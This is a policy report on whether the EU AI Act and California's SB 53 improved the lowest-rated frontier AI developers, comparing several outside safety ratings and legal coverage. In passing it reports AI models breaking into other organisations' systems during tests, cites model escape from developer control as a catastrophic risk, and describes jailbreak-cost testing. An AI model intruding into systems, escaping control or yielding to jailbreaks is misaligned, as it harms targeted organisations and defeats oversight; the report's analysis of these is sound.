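# Have AI Laws Raised the Weakest Developers? The Evidence from Outside Safety Ratings

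## The question and the laws

The European Union has required the largest AI developers to manage severe risks from their models since August 2025, and California has had a law with similar aims since January 2026. The laws address risks of mass harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Both apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, but they define the term by different thresholds, based mostly on the computing power used in training.

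Independent groups have graded AI developers' safety practices since before the laws took effect. An outside rating is a score or grade from a body that is neither the developer nor a regulator, and the weakest developers are the companies with the lowest scores. They have included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company; Meta, the owner of Facebook; the French company Mistral; and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The group changes between editions of the ratings, so a claim about "the weakest" is unclear unless it names them. The question is whether these companies published safety plans, tested their models or changed their conduct after the laws took effect, and whether the laws were the reason.

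### Why the weakest developer matters

Most regulation aims only to improve an industry on average, but the average is the wrong measure if any one developer could cause a catastrophe. Let *p*ᵢ be company *i*'s yearly chance of causing one, and assume the chances are independent. The chance that at least one company does so is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Suppose, with invented figures, that nine companies each have a 0.1% chance and a tenth has a 5% chance. The total is about 5.9%. Halving the risk at all nine safer companies lowers it to about 5.4%, while halving the risk at the tenth alone lowers it to about 3.4%.

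Economists call safety of this sort a weakest-link good. The usual example is a sea wall, which protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. The comparison is a little too strong for AI, because every company adds to the total risk, and the worst one accounts for most of it only if it is much worse than the rest.

The damage a company can do also depends on how capable its models are, so a careful company with a very capable model may do more harm than a careless one with a weak model. The incidents of summer 2026 are therefore awkward for the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is among the six companies above, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to the Greek site Newsit in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. But a company that tests and monitors less would have had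 less to disclose, so the other companies' silence is poor evidence that they were safer.

The remedy that follows from the argument is a legal floor, a minimum safety duty for every developer the law binds (a "covered developer"). Careful companies may already do more than this, so the floor's value depends on its effect on companies that would otherwise do less.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. All providers of such models must provide some documentation, but the duties on severe risk apply only to models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps,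 the usual measure of training compute). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and it may argue that its model does not belong in the class. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

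The Act sets out these four duties in *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

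Companies at the bottom of the ratings that are based outside the EU are still providers if they make their models available there, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an application. The exemptions for open-source models, which several of the six companies release, do not apply to models with systemic risk, so those carry the same duties as closed ones. A firm that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification.

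The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a separate document that independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025 (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply to everyone above the threshold, and the Code is one way to show compliance. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

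The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to fine anyone for breaking them during the first year. In that time the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code and treated signatories that fell short of it as acting in good faith. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and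 postponed other parts of the Act, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

So any rating from before August 2026 assessed the weakest developers when their European duty carried no fine and did not apply to some of their older models.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company above the compute threshold that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of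 more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's notion of systemic risk is much wider and includes effects on public health and fundamental rights.

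A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must describe, among other things, the capability thresholds at which the company would regard a model as dangerous, what it does when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors and how it secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

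Every developer above the compute threshold publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers publish a short list of facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of a model card, the document developers commonly publish with a model to describe it and report its safety tests.

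Other information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Every developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office's first yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated, is due from January 2027, so no outside rating could have used it yet.

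A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. He sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has duties but faces no such penalty for neglecting them.

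### Later state laws and federal pre-emption

Two other states have passed laws on frontier developers, but neither law is in force yet. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits begin in 2028. Companies may prepare for a law before it applies, so both laws could still have influenced what companies did in 2026.

The more serious uncertainty in the United States has been pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the attorney general to set up a task force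 to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these moves was a statute. Even so, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a lighter, notice-based law before any court had ruled. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the work of the earlier one, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

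The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. Its first version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both houses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December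 2026. So although SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, the companies have had some reason to wonder how long it would last.

### Reasons to expect an effect, and to doubt it

In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature said that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. If that is right, the companies that had published little or nothing had the most to change once the law made reporting mandatory. The law also exposes a large enough company to a lawsuit if it ignores its own framework, where before 2026 it risked mainly embarrassment. Because the law applies to every large developer, it weakens the excuse that caution only helps one's rivals.

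The reason for doubt is that SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the near-final bill's approach "very light-touch" and observed that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers had only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. The committee also reported that amendments made to meet opponents' concerns had removed the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. The last two changes bear directly on the weakest developers because they reduce the number of companies that must meet the law's requirements.

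The remaining provisions give companies little reason to promise much. A company is penalized for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is safer in court than a strict one. The penalties are also small. A single maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.001% for one with $100 billion.

The EU's duties go further, since a provider must test its model and reduce the risks it finds. But Article 55 requires the provider to satisfy the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential. The article does not by itself require the provider to publish its results. A company could therefore do much more testing because of the law, or no more than before, and look the same to an outside rater.

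### The claim in four premises

The claim that the laws raised the weakest developers is really four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The laws cover the weakest developers.
2. Those developers then did better on the things that the laws require.
3. Their better documents went together with better testing and better conduct.
4. The improvement would not have happened anyway.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim only about 41%. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the claim more likely false than true. The later sections discuss the premises in order.

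The first can fail simply because a model was trained with too little compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 is below both, though the Commission can still designate it. California's legislators knew that they were leaving companies out. In their findings, they wrote of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, in which case the state may need another law.

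The second premise is the easiest to check, because much of what California requires is a public document, which a company has either published or not. Checking the third means looking for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with severe harm, such as weapons development or cyberattack, or act outside human control. A company can publish a respectable framework and run few such tests, or run them and release the model regardless of the results.

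The fourth premise is the hardest. The legislature itself found that the major developers published frameworks before any law required them to, so a laggard might have followed without a law, under pressure from customers or after a scandal of its own. One way to estimate what would have happened without the laws is to compare the covered companies with developers not bound by a law over the same period. If the uncovered developers improved as much, the law probably added little. But they are uncovered because they are smaller, use less compute or do not sell in the places concerned, and any of those differences could affect how they behave with or without a law. They may also copy what the covered companies publish, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

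## How the ratings are made

Whether the weakest developers improved depends partly on the rater and what it measures. Some raters score only the documents a company publishes. Others look at the tests it discloses, how its models behave, or how open it is in general. A company can rise on one measure while falling on another, and some raters have not updated their scores since the laws took effect.

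### Grades from a panel

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the only one of the ratings that covers all six of xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, also grades Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute chose the nine companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026 and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

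The Index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has run on its flagship model, and the part that outsiders played in them.
- Current harms (9): the models' results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, military use and the company's response to serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4): the content of the published framework.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
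- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): technical openness, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying.

Each indicator is a topic with no points of its own, and the institute's staff compile a file of facts on it for every company. For this edition they collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and journalism. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine answered, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. This probably hurt their ratings, because a company can use the survey to get credit for practices it has never made public. It also meant the panel had only public material on four of the six weakest developers.

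Seven outside experts then read the files. Most are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University. One, Sneha Revanur, runs an advocacy group for AI regulation. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert may give the most weight to outside testing and another to whether the company tested for the right dangers.

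The reviewers' grades are then averaged. An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as 0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by 0.3. Suppose four reviewers give a company C, C−, D+ and D for its safety framework. The domain score is (2.0 + 1.7 + 1.3 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 1.5. If the company scores 0.9, 1.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in the other five domains, its overall score is the unweighted average of all six, 0.90, which is a D−.

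The published figures suggest that the institute rounds down to the nearest letter. xAI got an F for a score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D− (0.7) than to zero. The institute may not always do this, since it prints both a C and a C+ for OpenAI's 2.28. If it does round down, an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, and a company could rise from 0 to 0.6 in a domain without its letter changing. The institute publishes decimals for the overall score but only letters for the domains, so small improvements at the bottom are hard to detect in the domains where the laws should have produced them.

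The averaging also dilutes any effect of the laws. Risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains closest to what the EU and California require, make up a third of the overall score, so a company that gained a full letter grade in both would raise its overall score by only 0.33. If one of four reviewers in a domain changes their grade by a full letter, the overall score shifts by about 0.04, even if the company has not changed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a score moved because the company changed or because a reviewer's priorities did. It acknowledges that letting experts choose their own emphasis can make the grades less consistent.

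The ratings are also somewhat circular. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company has signed the EU Code, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff also listed for reviewers, domain by domain, the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the later state laws. They told reviewers that this was background and set no grading thresholds. Even so, a reviewer who has just read what a law requires may mark a company down for not doing it, so a law could lower a weak company's grade even if the company hasn't changed.

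After coming last, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so the objection has some force for indicators such as protecting safeguards from later fine-tuning, which is very hard once the weights are public. The objection is much weaker for whether a company tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored higher.

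### Scores for documents

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve of them. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who in the company is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer, then 50%, 75% or 90% for better answers and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

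*Indicator Risk Identification* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reproduces part of SaferAI's scoring sheet. One criterion is whether a company's framework covers the risks known from the literature, and another is whether it justifies leaving any out. Anthropic scored 50% on the first and 10% on the second, and the two have equal weight, so their average is 30%. Together they make up 40% of the risk-identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so they contribute 3 points to Anthropic's overall score. With the same weights, a company that had said nothing about known risks and then wrote a decent account of them, raising its score on the first criterion from 0% to 50%, would gain 2.5 points overall.

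The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that matched all of these best scores would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score highest on governance, at 75%, and lowest on risk analysis, at 39%.

A weak company could therefore triple its score by copying commitments that its competitors have already made, so it cannot easily argue that they are impossible to write down. But 54% is an upper estimate of what is practical. No single company has made all of these commitments, and some of them, such as a dedicated executive risk officer, cost a small developer relatively more than a large one. The percentages also do not measure safety. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and a company could score well by defining clear thresholds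 and then setting them too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues say that they check whether a commitment is present but cannot check whether it is any good.

SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores.

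Coverage is a bigger problem for this report's question, because a company without a framework gets no score. Of the six weakest developers, only Meta and xAI were among the twelve companies rated. The other four had published no framework to rate. The median score can therefore fall even when weak developers improve. If Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba each published a thin first framework that scored 8%, the median would fall from 18% to 16%.

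SaferAI's dates are more helpful. It was already using 65 criteria in July 2025, two weeks before the European duties began, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Its first edition, in 2024, used a different method and drew on everything the companies published. The figures of 54% and 18% come from an assessment that closed before February 2026, too early for SB 53 to have had much time to work. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026, so the two figures do not describe the frameworks after that update.

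METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the same twelve frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), last revised on 9 December 2025, lists nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment, and marks each as present or absent. For some elements, it also quotes the matching passages of the EU Code and SB 53. Meta's framework had all nine elements and xAI's had six, while SaferAI gave the same documents 21% and 16%. These results are compatible because one clear sentence is enough for METR to mark an element as present, and SaferAI might give that sentence 10%.

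METR also keeps a simpler list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and so promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve that had published a framework and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. IBM and Samsung had each published something short of a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so the list omits them. An older copy still listed xAI's framework as a draft and the chipmaker NVIDIA as having published nothing. The list gives links and dates, and METR warns that including a document does not endorse it, so the list is good evidence of when a framework appeared but no evidence of its quality.

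### Scores for disclosure and for behaviour

AI Lab Watch tried to cover what companies do as well as what they promise. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, collected public information on whether seven companies were taking them, and weighted the results by how important he thought each action was. Each company gets a percentage in each category, such as sharing information about incidents and risks, planning for the sudden arrival of dangerous capabilities, and protecting model weights from theft. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, three of the seven, all scored 0% on planning.

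The weights are Stein-Perlman's own judgement. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the current version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers", though he thought them much better than nothing, and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it after a last update on 15 September 2025, six weeks after the European duties began and two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The ratings can therefore serve as a baseline for California's law but cannot show its effects.

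Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on transparency in general. In the December 2025 edition, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton gave 13 companies scores out of 100, based on 100 indicators that include what data they trained on, how they built the model and how people use it. The researchers ask each company to submit a report on itself. Only 30% of the companies they approached agreed, down from 74% in 2024. For six companies, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team gathered the information itself with some help from an AI agent. The average score fell 17 points in a year to 41, but the researchers had also made several indicators harder, so the drop does not only reflect less openness.

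Much of this has little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM came first with 95, but METR lists it among the companies that have not published a framework for severe risks. A developer could fully meet the requirements of SB 53 and still score badly here by not disclosing information about its training data.

The most direct way to rate a company's safeguards is to attack its models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) did this for four leading models. The researchers worked out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model (get round its safeguards) reliably enough for it to help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. They tested all the models under identical conditions, so the result does not depend on what a company chooses to publish. The leaderboard does not cover other kinds of conduct, such as how a company secures its weights or uses its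 models internally. It also has no edition from before the laws, so it cannot yet show a change. The safety benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's current-harms domain are a cheaper version of the same idea.

| Rating | What it rates | Result | Which of the six it covers | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | All four kinds of evidence, mixed | Letter grade, 0 to 4.3 | All | 3 June 2026 |
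| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Documents | 0–100% | Meta, xAI | Before February 2026; later update July 2026 |
| METR, comparison | Documents | Nine elements, present or absent | Meta, xAI | December 2025 |
| METR, list of Seoul signatories | Whether a document exists | Published or not | Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman) | Disclosed tests and other reported actions | 0–100% | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | September 2025 |
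| Stanford CRFM | Transparency | 0–100 | All but Z.ai | December 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Model behaviour | Cost of a successful attack | Tests four leading models | July 2026 |

### One invented company

Suppose a developer called Northfield publishes an excellent safety framework in March. Northfield promises that before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, bring in outside evaluators, and hold the model back if it crosses a threshold. In April it releases a new model without running any of the tests or publishing a model card, and within days users get the model to help them with cyberattacks.

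METR would add Northfield to its list of companies with a framework, alongside Anthropic, and its comparison could credit Northfield with all nine elements. SaferAI might well rank Northfield first, since its promises are firm and detailed and the best score in the 2025 paper was only 34%. All three results would be correct, because they describe Northfield's document, which is good.

Suppose the panel for the Future of Life Institute's Index gives Northfield a B− (2.7) for its framework, a D (1.0) for both current harms and information sharing, and an F for risk assessment, existential safety and governance. The average is 0.78, a D−. Without the framework it would have been 0.33, an F. Northfield would avoid a failing grade because of a promise it broke within a month, unless the reviewers used their discretion to mark the framework down for the April release.

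If Stein-Perlman were still updating his scorecard, Northfield would probably get a low score on it, with a little credit for its plans. Stanford's researchers would also give it a low score, but mainly because it discloses nothing about its data and model, and an honest company that disclosed as little would do no better. FAR.AI would find the model easy to attack, and this is the only one of the three results based on what the model does.

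Some real developers resemble Northfield. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

Unlike Northfield, a second hypothetical developer, Easton, tests every model thoroughly, fixes what it finds and publishes nothing. SaferAI would not rate it, and METR would either omit it or list it among the developers that had failed to publish. The Future of Life Institute's panel would have nothing to grade for risk assessment unless Easton answered the survey. Easton would look worse than Northfield on almost every rating, and every rating except FAR.AI's would mislead a customer who wanted the safer model.

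### Silence and unverified claims

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot fully solve this problem. Companies control what they disclose, which makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Companies rarely reveal what they spend on securing model weights, for instance, so the institute looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks. It also says it cannot independently check companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It could therefore give too low a grade to a company like Easton, or too high a grade to a company that reports tests it ran badly or not at all.

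A disclosure law changes how serious the first error is. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 companies run serious tests and half of those publish the results. Of the 75 silent companies, 25 have run tests, or one in three. If a law then leads 45 of the 50 to publish, only five of the 55 silent companies have run tests, or one in eleven. Silence is then much stronger evidence of poor practice, and a panel would be right to grade it more harshly.

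But no company in this example has changed how it tests. The average grade for risk assessment would still rise, because the panel would have results from 45 companies instead of 25. A rise in the scores after January 2026 could therefore reflect more publication alone. That would still be useful, since outsiders can check and criticise published tests. Such a rise would support the second premise, that the companies did better on what the law requires, but not the third, about testing and conduct.

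SB 53 may also reduce the second error, because its penalty for false statements gives raters somewhat more reason to take a large developer's reports at face value. But if the penalties also push companies to write vaguer frameworks, those companies' SaferAI scores would fall.

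## Which of the weakest developers the laws cover

xAI is the only one of the six companies that both laws clearly cover. Meta is almost certainly covered in Europe and probably in California. For Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the answer depends mainly on how much compute they used in training, which developers rarely disclose.

### Who signed the EU Code

By September 2026, 21 companies, including Mistral, had signed the whole EU Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the Commission lists it separately, and the company must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta openly refused. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*,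 reported that it had declined to sign when the first names came out on 1 August 2025.

The Code's safety and security chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, but much smaller companies, such as the French start-up Pleias, have signed the whole Code. Mistral's signature therefore doesn't show that it has such a model. xAI's does suggest that it has one, because xAI signed only that chapter, which would be of no use to it otherwise. Signing isn't associated with better safety ratings either. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index, Mistral and xAI both got an F, while Meta, which didn't sign, came fourth of nine.

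### Compute and revenue

The evidence on compute is best for xAI. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, written soon after the governor signed SB 53, counted three models above the law's thresholds, from companies "like OpenAI and xAI". The article gives the maximum fine as $10 million, ten times the enacted figure, so its count may be rough too. If it is right about xAI, the company is above the Californian threshold and therefore far above the European one.

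Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, which puts that model above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Muse Spark, the newer flagship that the Index graded, is very likely above the European threshold and may be above both.

A rule of thumb gives a rough idea for some of the others. Training a model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations for each parameter involved, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25, the figure Meta reported. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token and so need much less compute than their total size suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new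 Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists the active parameters of several of them, and from these one can work out how much text a company would need to reach each threshold:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | about 50 billion | 33 trillion | 330 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
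| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |

Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the amounts in the third column are realistic, and any of these three models could be on either side of the European threshold. A training set ten times as large would be very unusual. The rule leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which also count towards both thresholds and can use a lot of compute. If the first stage had just reached the European threshold, the later stages would have to use about nine times as much compute as the first to pass the Californian one.

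Meta and Alibaba each take in more than $100 billion a year, far above the $500 million revenue threshold. xAI has shared an owner with the social network X since 2025, so X's revenue counts towards its total and almost certainly takes it over the threshold. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count if the same people control both. Mistral and Z.ai are much smaller and were probably below the threshold in 2025, the year that determines duties in 2026.

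| Company | EU Code | Above the EU compute threshold? | Above the Californian compute threshold? | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | Unknown, plausible | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Unknown, close | Unlikely | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Unknown, close | Unlikely | Unknown |
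| Z.ai | Not on the list | Unknown, close | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The first premise is therefore strong for xAI and Meta but weak for the rest, especially in California. If Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai are below California's compute threshold, SB 53 requires nothing of them, and any improvement in their ratings after January 2026 would need another explanation.

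### How a company can fall outside the floor

Z.ai probably falls outside California's floor only because it uses too little compute. Its GLM-5.3 scored 45 on a general index of model ability run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind the best open model in Tom's Hardware's comparison and seven ahead of Mistral Large 4. The model uses only 40 billion parameters at a time. A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, but it misses companies that build capable models with little compute. The European Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

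None of the six is known to be outside because of revenue alone. That would require training a model with more than 10^26 operations while taking in less than $500 million a year, which is hard to afford. Mistral is the most likely of the six to get there, and it would then have only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm, notes that even these developers must not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks and must tell employees about their rights. Only large developers have to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The rule on affiliates prevents a rich group from avoiding the floor by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with few sales, so Alibaba, whose cloud division develops its models, could not avoid it that way.

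A company can also decline to sign the EU Code, as Meta has, but the Act's duties still apply to it. According to Mätzler, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The AI Office therefore uses the Code as a standard even for companies that rejected it. By not signing, Meta gave up the reduced scrutiny and smaller fines that Bertuzzi reported signatories could expect. Counting signatures to measure the law's coverage would wrongly exclude Meta and would count Mistral as bound by a chapter that may not apply to it.

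DeepSeek is the best example of a company that the law binds but the regulator may struggle to reach, if one of its models is above the European threshold. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models and questions about copyright to about twenty, including Chinese firms. The Commission has not named the companies, so DeepSeek may have received questions about safety, only questions about copyright, or nothing.

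If DeepSeek did receive questions, false answers could bring a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if a provider's answers are insufficient. But a fine is hard to collect from a company whose staff and assets are in China, and California's attorney general would have the same trouble collecting on a court judgment. An order to withdraw a model would also have little effect, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and people who have already downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. However, open weights do let the regulator test the model without the company's cooperation.

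### The rules that bind the Chinese companies

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are subject to substantial regulation in China, some of it stricter than anything in California. In the Summer 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute summarises these rules and sorts them by legal force, so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by American norms.

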